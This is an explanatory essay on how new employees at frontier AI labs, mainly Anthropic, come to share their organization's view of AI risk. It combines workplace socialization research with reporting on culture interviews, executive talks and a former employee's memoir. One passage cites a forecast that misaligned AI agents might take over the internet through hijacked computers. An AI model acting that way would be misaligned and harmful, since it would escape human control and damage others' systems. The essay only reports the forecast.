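# How new staff at AI labs come to share their organization's view of AI risk

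## What a house view on AI risk is

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Safety organizations are bodies outside the labs that research, evaluate or fund work on the dangers of AI. Staff at both the labs and these organizations talk about those dangers more bluntly than is usual in other industries. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

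Each of these organizations has a house view, the set of claims about AI risk and strategy that it treats as settled in its planning and discussions. Banks use the same phrase for the official forecast that their analysts work from. A claim belongs to the house view when colleagues can build on it without arguing for it again. The claim may be unproven, and some colleagues may doubt it, since people can plan around a claim without believing it. Even leaders differ. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but saw the risks and safeguards differently, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Yet twelve days later they published a joint statement of OpenAI's core belief.

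### The three parts of a house view

Factual claims concern how likely a catastrophe is and how soon powerful AI will come. A person's credence in such a claim is the probability they assign it, from 0 to 1. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a credence of 0.5 that a minimal form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

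The labs do not agree on the facts. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said that the AGI era had begun. Legg replied that he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Both men could examine the same model, and each gave an answer that suited his employer, though two executives of competing firms are a very small sample.

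Strategic premises concern what to do, given the facts. Anthropic's best-known one is the race to the top, its name for leading commercially in order to raise safety standards across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that a careful company publishes its safety methods and other companies adopt them. Its good practices also attract recruits, and competitors copy those practices to avoid losing talent. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The premise is that Anthropic's existence lowers total risk. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so a new employee cannot check this premise against events, as they will be able to check Legg's forecast in 2028. They have to judge it by the arguments, the company's record and how far they trust the people telling them.

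The last part of a house view is the norms about what staff may say, and organizations seldom write all of these down. In *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe describes an interview with Miles McCain, an Anthropic researcher, about AI misleading people. Afterward, McCain mentioned a former professor who expected AI to improve advice across the board. Manthorpe told him he should have said so on the record. "That's not the Anthropic way," McCain answered. This is only one remark, and McCain may have been half joking, but Manthorpe thought it typical of a company whose people sometimes seem afraid of sounding too positive.

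At OpenAI, the dispute has been about whether staff can disagree openly. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they wrote that staff had always been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to. The letter gives only their side, but their complaint shows how a norm about disagreement operates. If conduct that was normal last month is now a ground for dismissal, they argued, everyone who remains has to guess what is allowed.

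A change in one part of a house view can change another. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that proposals to slow AI down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of that time. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time has become more useful. Someone who joined Anthropic in late 2026 would therefore have heard different strategic advice from Amodei, its chief executive, than someone who joined in 2023.

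### Four house views in brief

Anthropic's leaders believe that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks of AI "very small", and that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. They want a careful company at the frontier, and since September 2026 they have also wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They welcome competition because they think it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, with proof of safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not name a first limit or anyone to enforce it.

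The leaders of Google DeepMind's new DeepMind Institute write that AGI is near, and Legg says that capabilities must not outrun safety. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and to slow the industry if needed (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the labs, rejects this approach. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that its researchers would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

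Amodei and Lifland agree that human choices change the size of the risk, but they disagree about how far it can fall without an international agreement. Amodei supports his position by noting that safeguards determine whether a criminal can misuse a model, and that careful training and inspection determine whether developers keep control of it. These examples show that choices matter, but not that the right ones would bring the risk down to "very small". Lifland's group thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair on this step, and it marks the claim as part of a house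 view, which people inside the organization reason from while outsiders still want an argument for it. Lifland also introduces the need for many years of slowdown as "our view".

All four sketches are based on what leaders and senior researchers have published. There is much more information about how ordinary staff talk at Anthropic than at the other organizations, and very little for Google DeepMind and the safety organizations, so a pattern at Anthropic may not hold elsewhere.

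### Why colleagues sound alike

Some agreement comes from selection, meaning that the organization hired or attracted people who already agreed with it. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. These people would have held views similar to Anthropic's when they joined. Amodei says that many later recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. This selects less strongly for shared views, since a person can admire a practice without sharing any particular estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.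 Selection probably explains less of the agreement among recent hires than it did among the first few dozen.

After their first morning, newcomers go through socialization, the process of taking on an organization's knowledge, norms and ways of seeing things. Manthorpe observed that Anthropic's dire warnings come "directly from the top" and that people throughout the organization repeat them. He took this as a sign that the company means what it says, and he may be right. But staff would also repeat the warnings if they had absorbed them from their leaders, or if they had arrived with the same fears. To detect socialization, one needs to know what the same people thought before they joined, but a visitor hears only how they talk now.

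Rules on speech can make colleagues sound alike even when their beliefs differ, because the rules affect voiced belief, meaning what a person says they believe to a given audience. When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for a job at Anthropic, he wrote a long public post about the move. He showed it to the communications staff of both employers before publishing, and added that he spoke only for himself. Nothing suggests that either employer changed his text. But a writer who knows communications staff will read a draft may leave things out without being asked.

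Staff can feel pressure to hide either optimism or alarm. McCain kept an optimistic opinion out of his interview. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Ben Goertzel, 2026) describes a researcher who left the industry saying that its builders privately believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Goertzel's account is second-hand, and he is a hostile critic of the labs' slowdown proposals. A gap between what the same people say in public and in anonymous surveys would be better evidence of speech rules, as would a change in what they say soon after they leave.

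Colleagues may also agree because they have seen the same evidence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement to the US government by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, several signatories cited their own work to explain their position. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do. If shared evidence produces the agreement, outsiders who examine it should tend to move toward the same view.

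The signatories work for competing companies with different house views, so their agreement is hard to attribute to any one firm's culture. They may still share a background, because people in the field often change employers. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, Korbak had earlier worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety organization. Signing the same statement also doesn't necessarily mean that people agree on much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose leaders praise competition, added a comment about a "deadly race" that humanity must coordinate to slow in order to survive.

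### What the agreement is worth

The four causes can all affect the same person. Someone worried about AI takes a job at a lab for that reason, reads test results that few outsiders have seen, picks up colleagues' phrases, and learns which opinions to keep out of interviews. A year later, that person expresses the organization's view of AI risk. It can be hard to tell whether they have learned something, changed their mind for bad reasons, such as wanting to fit in or to think well of a well-paid job, or only changed what they say.

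The answer matters outside the organization because governments, journalists and the public rely on lab staff as expert witnesses. Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Korbak and colleagues told OpenAI's overseers that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", which is surely true of risks that first appear in unreleased models. Reporters treat such people as a body of informed opinion. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, called the signatories of the July statement "AI insiders".

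Press coverage also tends to overstate their testimony. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option of slowing down. A CNN wire story, ABC30's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented this as a call for the slowdown itself. It is also unclear from the list of names why each person signed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so many employees were adding their names beside those of their own leaders. All the personal comments carry a notice that they represent no company's views, but the notice doesn't explain where the commenters' opinions came from.

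An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an official has a credence of 0.5 in some claim about AI and asks five lab employees, each of whom judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. All five say it is true. If each worked it out alone, the odds in favour become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and the official's credence should rise to about 0.99. If four of them simply adopted the fifth's view after joining, the odds are 0.7/0.3 and the credence should rise only to 0.7. If the lab hires only people who say the claim is true, or lets nobody say it is false, the official would have heard the same five answers either way, and the credence should stay at 0.5. If all five rely on the same test result, their agreement is about as strong as evidence as the test alone. An official who cannot tell which case applies does not know whether to raise the credence to 0.99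 or leave it at 0.5.

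## What research on newcomers in other workplaces has found

Management researchers have studied newcomers since the 1960s, in accounting firms, call centers and many other workplaces. Schein (1968) warned in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* that a new member can conform too much to an organization's norms as well as too little. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how newcomers come to feel about their employers, but much less about how they come to share their colleagues' beliefs.

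### The six tactics

The standard theory comes from *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977), a working paper that became a book chapter in 1979. It holds that people who have just joined an organization don't know what others expect of them. They find this unpleasant and look for cues about how to behave, so they are unusually easy to influence in their first weeks. The employer controls many of those cues. Van Maanen and Schein described six "tactics," which are choices an employer makes, knowingly or not, about how to bring people in.

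| Tactic | What the employer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Whether recruits go through it together | Police cadets train as a class; a small shop trains its one new assistant alone |
| Formal or informal | Whether recruits train away from the real work | A pilot starts in a simulator; a waiter learns during the dinner shift |
| Sequential or random | Whether the steps come in a known order | A junior doctor rotates through a set list of wards; a reporter takes whatever story comes in |
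| Fixed or variable | Whether the steps have a known timetable | An apprentice will qualify after four years; a young lawyer will make partner "when ready" |
| Serial or disjunctive | Whether an experienced colleague shows the way | A new teacher shadows an old one; a charity's first data analyst has no predecessor |
| Investiture or divestiture | Whether to affirm the recruit's identity or strip it away | A university hires a scholar to continue their own research; an army takes away recruits' hair and clothes |

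In 1986 the management scholar Gareth Jones built a questionnaire around the six pairs and placed them on a single scale, from institutionalized (the first tactic in each row) to individualized (its opposite). Institutionalized onboarding reduces uncertainty by giving everyone the same experiences and the same message about what the organization values and how to interpret events. The theory predicts that people who go through it will accept their role as they find it. Individualized onboarding leaves newcomers to work out their own responses from the values they arrived with, which should make them more anxious and more inclined to question and change how things are done. If the theory is right, a house view should spread fastest where recruits start in groups, hear the same talks away from their desks, and then learn the job from colleagues who already hold that view.

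Researchers disagree about the last pair. Van Maanen and Schein associated affirming a recruit's identity with the individualized approach, since an employer who does so wants to build on what the recruit brings. Jones grouped affirmation with the institutionalized tactics, which should produce conformity. The two views lead to opposite predictions about an employer that affirms its recruits. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best*, point out this reversal and a more basic problem with Jones's scale. At its individualized end, the employer offers no formal training, no information about what comes next and no mentor, which is closer to neglect than to encouraging independence. When studies using the scale find that newcomers are happier under institutionalized tactics, this may be because people like being looked after.

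### What surveys of newcomers show

Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics* (1996), tested the predictions by surveying business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates who described more institutionalized onboarding reported attempting and achieving less innovation in their roles. They also reported clearer roles, less stress, more commitment to the employer, stronger identification with it and less intention to quit. Graduates with more individualized onboarding rated their own performance more highly.

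The pattern fits the theory, but the data are all self-reported by the graduates, and their employers did not assign onboarding at random. A large bank, for example, may well have both a structured training program and jobs that leave little room for innovation, in which case the jobs alone could produce the result.

Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007), in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, pooled the results of 70 studies to test a model of how newcomers adjust. In the model, the employer's tactics and newcomers' own efforts to get information help them understand their role, feel able to do it and feel accepted by colleagues. This adjustment then leads to satisfaction, commitment, better performance and a lower chance of leaving. The data generally supported the model. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) updated this work in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational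 Socialization*, using 183 of the 256 suitable studies they found. They give more weight to acceptance by colleagues and to what newcomers do for themselves, such as seeking feedback and building relationships.

If newcomers do much of the work of fitting in themselves, they can pick up their organization's view without anyone setting out to teach it. Wanting to be accepted also gives them a motive to agree with colleagues, whether or not those colleagues are right. This last point is an inference, because neither meta-analysis tested whether accepted newcomers share their colleagues' opinions.

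### Selection and change in eight accounting firms

In *Matching People and Organizations*, Chatman (1991) followed 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest US accounting firms and compared each auditor's values with the firm's at entry and again about a year later. This separated selection from socialization, because the match at entry reflects selection and any change in an auditor's match over the year reflects what happened after the auditor joined.

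Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted faster. Those who went through the most vigorous socialization fitted the firm better than those who went through less, so fit did not depend only on the values recruits arrived with. The best-matched recruits were also more satisfied with their jobs and stayed longer.

That last finding suggests that agreement can grow because people who don't fit tend to leave. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a third of new hires leave within a year. Suppose that 100 people join an organization and 60 of them share its view of some question. If 30 of the 40 doubters leave in the first year, along with 5 of the others, 55 of the remaining 65 people share the view. Agreement has risen from 60% to about 85% although nobody has changed their mind, and anyone who compared only the two percentages might mistakenly conclude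 that onboarding had persuaded people.

### An hour at a call center

Studies that follow people over time still don't show that onboarding caused the change, since the keenest recruits may also seek out the most socialization. Cable and colleagues addressed this with an experiment at Wipro BPO, an Indian company whose agents answer customer calls for other firms. Indian call centers were routinely losing 50% to 70% of their staff each year, so the company had good reason to care about new agents' first day. New agents started in batches of 15 to 25, and between November 2010 and January 2011 the researchers assigned whole batches to different kinds of onboarding.

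All 605 agents received the usual training, which was mostly about skills, and 408 received nothing more. Another 101 spent an extra hour on Wipro's identity. A senior leader and a star employee each talked for 15 minutes about the company's values and why it was outstanding. The newcomers then wrote down what made them proud to join, discussed their answers, and got sweatshirts and a badge with the company's name. The remaining 96 spent the extra hour on their own identities. A leader told them that the job would let them express who they were. They did a short problem-solving exercise alone, wrote about themselves at their best, and used what they wrote to introduce themselves to their future colleagues. They also got sweatshirts and badges with their own names.

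Compared with the personal-identity group, turnover by the end of May 2011 was 27% higher in the company-identity group and 47% higher among agents who had only the usual training. After the researchers adjusted for age, experience, client account and other factors, the odds of leaving were about 3.5 times as high in the company-identity group as in the personal-identity group, and about 2.6 times as high with the usual training. Customers of one client gave the personal-identity group better ratings than the usual-training group, but not reliably better than the company-identity group.

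The comparison between the other two groups is more relevant to house views. An hour of talk about the company's values made no reliable difference to whether people stayed. In one statistical model, the agents who heard it did worse than those with the usual training, and in another they did better. The talk may still have changed the agents' views of Wipro, but nobody asked them afterward whether they thought it was outstanding. Cable and colleagues expect company-centered onboarding to change newcomers' values more than the personal kind does. They worry that an organization that hires similar people and then makes them more similar may adapt badly when circumstances change, a problem James March explored in his 1991 model of organizational learning.

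The size of the effect on turnover is uncertain. The researchers assigned agents in batches rather than individually, and they calculated margins of error by grouping agents into only four client accounts, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. The senior leaders also spoke without a script, so some of the difference could come from who gave the talk.

Since 2023, researchers have alleged data fabrication in several of Gino's other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint work, Cable and Staats state that Gino was not involved in collecting the Wipro data. Cable adds that they hold those data and have replicated the results. They do not hold the data from the paper's other study, a laboratory experiment on 175 students with results in the same direction. Gino led the data collection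 for that study. The Wipro field experiment is therefore safer to rely on than the laboratory experiment.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

US federal judges are about as hard to pressure as any employees, because they have life tenure and long professional training in making up their own minds. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied what happened when these judges attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week economics course that ran from 1976 to 1998. Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of it, and the organizers put the judges up at a beachside hotel. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who disagreed about a great deal, although one regular instructor recalled that the liberal economists got topics on which they could do little harm, such as supply and demand. By 1990, 40% of federal judges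 had attended.

Judges who sign up for such a course may already be changing their minds, so Ash and colleagues compared only judges who attended at some point. They looked at how each judge's work changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who went in other years. The exact year of attendance was partly luck, because places went to whoever applied first and the course had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so trained judges were unlikely to be hearing different kinds of cases.

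After the course, the judges' written opinions moved closer to the language of economics. The researchers measured how close each opinion came to a list of economics terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs", using software that places words with similar uses close together. In the years just after the course, attendees' opinions moved toward the list by about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread among opinions). In the early period, when the ideas were newer to most lawyers, the shift was about half a standard deviation. The judges did not use more statistical terms or sound more like law journals in general, so they seem to have picked up the concepts of economics but not its methods.

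Attendees also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies, which early scholars of law and economics had often criticized. They became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and the sentences they imposed grew about 20% longer. The course had not emphasized criminal law, so the judges were apparently extending a general way of thinking, in which harsher penalties deter crime, to criminal cases. The likelihood of a prison sentence rose about 8 points for crimes that did not involve drugs, but for drug crimes the rise was about 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Friedman liked to open his lectures with the case for legalizing drugs, so some judges may have absorbed their teachers' opinions along with the economics.

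Most votes stayed the same, however. For a broader measure of conservative voting in economic cases, the researchers' most cautious estimate is a rise of 5 percentage points. Before the course, 46% of these votes were already conservative, so by that estimate about 9% of the remaining 54% changed (0.05/0.54). Ash and colleagues note that this is close to an earlier estimate of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting.

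The evidence on regulatory votes is weaker because, in most versions of the analysis, future attendees were already moving against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. This drift disappears under some reasonable changes to the method, but the researchers cannot rule out that judges enrolled because their views were shifting. The influence may also have continued after the two-week course. The organizers mailed the judges material and invited them to further events, and attendees appointed by Republicans became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Some of the apparent effect of the course's ideas may therefore have come from the people the judges met.

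The change in language also faded in the long run, while the change in regulatory votes was more durable. The method probably explains part of the fading, because the comparison judges eventually took the course themselves and economic language was spreading through the courts anyway. Even so, the fading is a reason not to judge the lasting effect of training by vocabulary alone.

Judges have no manager, so it is hard to explain their new rulings as attempts to please one. They had some career motives, since attending the lectures seems to have improved district judges' chances of promotion under Republican presidents. But new employees at an AI lab have much stronger reasons to go along with their organization's view, because they have a manager, a probationary period and perhaps valuable shares. If two weeks of lectures can change some federal judges' views, months inside a lab probably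 change some employees' views too.

It is less clear whether the judges became better informed. Ash and colleagues cite the economists Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, who found that losing parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by trained judges. That suggests the judges had learned something useful. But later judges did not cite the attendees' opinions any more often than before.

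### What these studies leave unmeasured

Hardly any of this research measures beliefs about disputed facts. The outcomes in the 2024 review by Bauer and colleagues are social acceptance, role clarity, mastery of tasks, perceived fit, satisfaction, commitment, intentions to leave, performance and well-being. Role clarity is a kind of knowledge, but it concerns questions that someone at work can answer, such as who signs off an audit at an accounting firm, whereas nobody at an AI lab knows how likely a catastrophe is.

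A change in values, such as an auditor coming to care more about teamwork, also differs from a change in beliefs about AI risk, because only the change in beliefs can make someone more or less accurate. None of the usual questionnaires would detect a rise in a researcher's credence in an AI catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.4. The researcher could score highly on commitment, satisfaction and fit while privately thinking that the company's forecasts are nonsense.

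The study of judges comes closest, because it records decisions with real consequences. But a judge's vote against an environmental agency reflects a mix of their view of what the regulation costs, their values, and their reading of the law. Studies of newcomers' language have a similar limitation, because people can adopt a phrase without believing the claim it expresses.

Researchers could run a direct test at an AI lab or safety organization by asking applicants, before they had an offer, how likely they thought a few specific claims were to be true. They would ask the same questions anonymously a month and a year after the applicants started work, and would keep asking those who left. They would also need a comparison group, such as people who received an offer but went to work elsewhere. If both groups changed their estimates by the same amount, the likelier cause would be news about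 AI that everyone had seen. If only those who joined changed theirs, researchers would still have to find out whether the new staff had seen better evidence or had just spent a year among people who agreed with each other.

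## How lab staff meet the house view: hiring, onboarding, leaders' talks and daily conversation

The evidence on how new staff come to share a lab's view of AI risk comes from reporters' interviews, leaked messages and a few memoirs, mostly about Anthropic and often from people who have left the company. No AI lab is known to have surveyed its recruits before and after they joined. The available accounts show fairly well what newcomers hear, but are much weaker evidence of what newcomers end up believing.

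### Before the first day

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task, according to *Scoop*, an August 2026 Axios story. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. The accounts may differ because, according to a former employee, Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Candidates must also describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

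Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has held culture interviews since it was founded, but the stock question seems to be newer. Two former employees told Axios that interviews did not always include it, and candidates on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, reported being asked it in 2025. Dario Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so the company may have added the question to screen out people who mainly want money.

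Former employees told the Washington Post that even candidates for back-office and policy jobs at Anthropic had a culture interview. A hiring manager, presumably joking at least in part, described it in a text message to an unsuccessful candidate as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The Post's November 2026 report, "Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future", draws on interviews with more than a dozen people. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes it at length. An engineer who interviewed at Anthropic told The Information that its recruiters also question many candidates' former colleagues and friends about their character.

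The interview selects for commitment more directly than for beliefs about risk. A candidate who put the chance of catastrophe at only 2% could still sincerely say they would accept worthless stock, because preventing even that small a risk might be worth a fortune. But someone who thought the danger was imaginary would struggle to give the same answer sincerely.

Candidates can also learn from the interview what the company wants to hear. One writer on Blind told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustaining business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The writer could infer the preferred answer without being told, and so could anyone who read the post. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on a private coach or on practice interviews with engineers from leading AI labs. Amodei's ideas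 feature prominently in Anthropic's interviews, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Post's report, so a sensible candidate would read his essays beforehand. That candidate may have explained Anthropic's reasoning aloud several times before receiving an offer.

As more candidates learn the preferred answer, the question gets worse at identifying the sincere ones. To use invented figures, suppose half of all candidates really would accept the loss, and 90% of those say so. If 30% of the other half also say so, a "yes" raises the chance that a candidate is sincere from 50% to 75%. If coaching and gossip increase that 30% to 80%, a "yes" raises the chance only to 53%. Once most candidates know the answer, the question mainly gives them practice in saying that safety comes before money. Interviewers also get practice in defining the culture,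 since they have to decide what it is before they can judge who fits it.

Early recruits faced a costlier test. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls that when he was about to join in late 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and added that all the co-founders had made the pledge. Vendrov wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. A pledge tests sincerity better than an interview answer because it costs something. It also gives a new employee a reason to hope the company deserves the sacrifice.

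By then Vendrov had decided to join, after a casual chat with one of the co-founders about how to make AI go well. Vendrov argued that the government would do nothing until far too late, so any strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder told him he was wrong. He said serious people in Washington were watching closely, and they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he made up his mind. The co-founder may well have been right, but Vendrov was won over by an impressive person's claim to inside knowledge, which he had no way to check.

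### The chief executive's talks and memos

New staff at Anthropic then hear regularly from Dario Amodei. He said in a podcast interview that he spends a third or more of his working time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour, with a document of three or four pages, on subjects that range from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call these talks "Dario Vision Quests", and a large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video. Between talks he posts his thoughts and answers employees' questions on Slack.

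Anyone who attends every talk hears Amodei for about 24 hours a year, while the call center agents at Wipro spent one hour on their company's values. Anthropic's growth probably makes the talks more important. The company had about 2,500 employees in February 2026 and more than 5,000 by late November, so at least half of its staff had been there for nine months or less. A newcomer who asks a nearby colleague for guidance may be asking someone almost as new, and the talks and Slack posts are the one source that all staff share.

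According to the Post, Amodei's output has established a set of beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass people, that the United States has to hold back AI development in China, and that Claude might be conscious. A newcomer can easily accept that Claude *might* be conscious, since so little is known about consciousness. But the claim about China is a policy judgment on which well-informed people disagree, and a newcomer who treats it as obvious has accepted it without working through the arguments. The list is the reporters' summary of what their sources told them, however, and nobody has polled the staff.

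In a 2022 memo that came to light in court records, Amodei wrote that the current course of AI development made him think there was a 20 to 30% chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He added that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A recruit who would have guessed 5% on their own might say 15% after reading the memo, without having learned anything about AI. No before-and-after estimates exist, so whether this happened at Anthropic is conjecture. Anchoring would also have mattered less for the many early recruits who came from the AI safety community, where people were already comparing such numbers.

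Regular talks also let leaders explain a change in the house view quickly. Around the time of the podcast interview, Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy, the published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It dropped a pledge not to train models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The company cited competition and a lack of regulation, and critics saw a retreat from its founding identity. Some employees had presumably joined partly because of the old pledge, and Amodei could explain the change to them in person within two weeks.

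Vendrov (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of what staff take from all this in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, a companion essay to the memoir. He argues that thousands of people can coordinate only on a message of about five words, and that Anthropic's is "we are the good guys". A former employee who left in 2026 similarly told the Post that because staff see themselves as the responsible ones, they think it is responsible for the company to gain more power. On this account, newcomers mainly absorb a moral conclusion, and the arguments and probabilities behind it matter less. Both Vendrov and the former employee are critics who left, and a contented employee might describe the same attitude as ordinary pride in the work. Vendrov also thinks that many people at Anthropic are wholeheartedly pursuing the good and that the company has made serious sacrifices.

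### Vendrov's months at Anthropic

Vendrov's memoir, which covers October 2022 to May 2023, is the closest public record of how a house view affects someone day to day. He says that he wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than the exact words, and has changed some identifying details. He also says that emotionally intense moments are overrepresented, partly because he remembers them more clearly and partly because he can describe them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He had a junior role at Anthropic when it had about forty people, and he says he has very little idea of what happens there now.

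Soon after Vendrov started, someone said at lunch, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning the risk that AI could destroy humanity or ruin its future. One of Vendrov's teammates disagreed, saying some of them were there because the technology was really cool and they wanted to build cool things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

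Nobody rebuked the teammate, and the nod may have been a concession. But a newcomer at that table could learn within seconds which of the two remarks was normal. The exchange also shows that hiring had not produced complete agreement, even with only forty people and a culture interview. If nobody had contradicted the first speaker, Vendrov might have left lunch thinking everyone agreed.

By November he was losing motivation. He had expected to help set Anthropic's strategy for deploying AI beneficially, but found that others had already made most of the decisions. The company would pursue what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to earn revenue, raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. He also doubted its main approach to alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic was training its models to be helpful, honest and harmless,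 and he did not see how that would scale.

He weighed these doubts against several facts. His colleagues were brilliant, the leaders were very responsive to criticism, the company was testing its ideas empirically, and he knew from earlier research that he tended to like his own grand theories too much. "I swallow my doubts", he writes. Each fact was a sensible reason for a junior employee to defer to others, but together they meant that he came to give little weight to an objection he had not answered.

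In December a friend told him at the opera that he was unhappy. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered, yet he found his colleagues' arguments very persuasive and could not win any of them. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments and stronger evidence. He may have lost because his colleagues were right. They had also probably made their case many times before, while he was still working his out. Events have since favored the company on the commercial question, and it is now among the most valuable in the world. It is still unclear whether its approach to alignment will work for much more capable systems.

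Staff also learned in ways that had little to do with argument. After Anthropic brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it had made him uncomfortable, that they were not there to get rich and eat caviar, and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Staff who read the post learned something about how they were expected to feel about luxury. When Vendrov told his manager that he was not getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours so that he could do those projects as well as what the organization needed, which left the organization's priorities unchanged.

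Vendrov took his deepest doubts to people outside the lab. One night, unable to sleep, he was thinking about a tweet that asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their AI assistants the character of a traumatized bureaucrat. As an insider, he thought it was obvious that corporate customers and governments wanted exactly that. He messaged the tweet's author, a stranger, and they talked by phone. The stranger sent him on to a friend, who laughed at Vendrov's fears and said his own professional training was in getting people to talk to him forever.

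Afterward Vendrov considered reporting the second conversation to Anthropic's security staff, but decided against it because he could not recall sharing anything confidential. The worry was reasonable, since an FBI agent had recently told the whole company that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting it. But when secrecy keeps newcomers from discussing their work freely with outsiders, they have fewer people with whom to check what colleagues say and will hear mostly from those who share the house view, even if nobody intends this.

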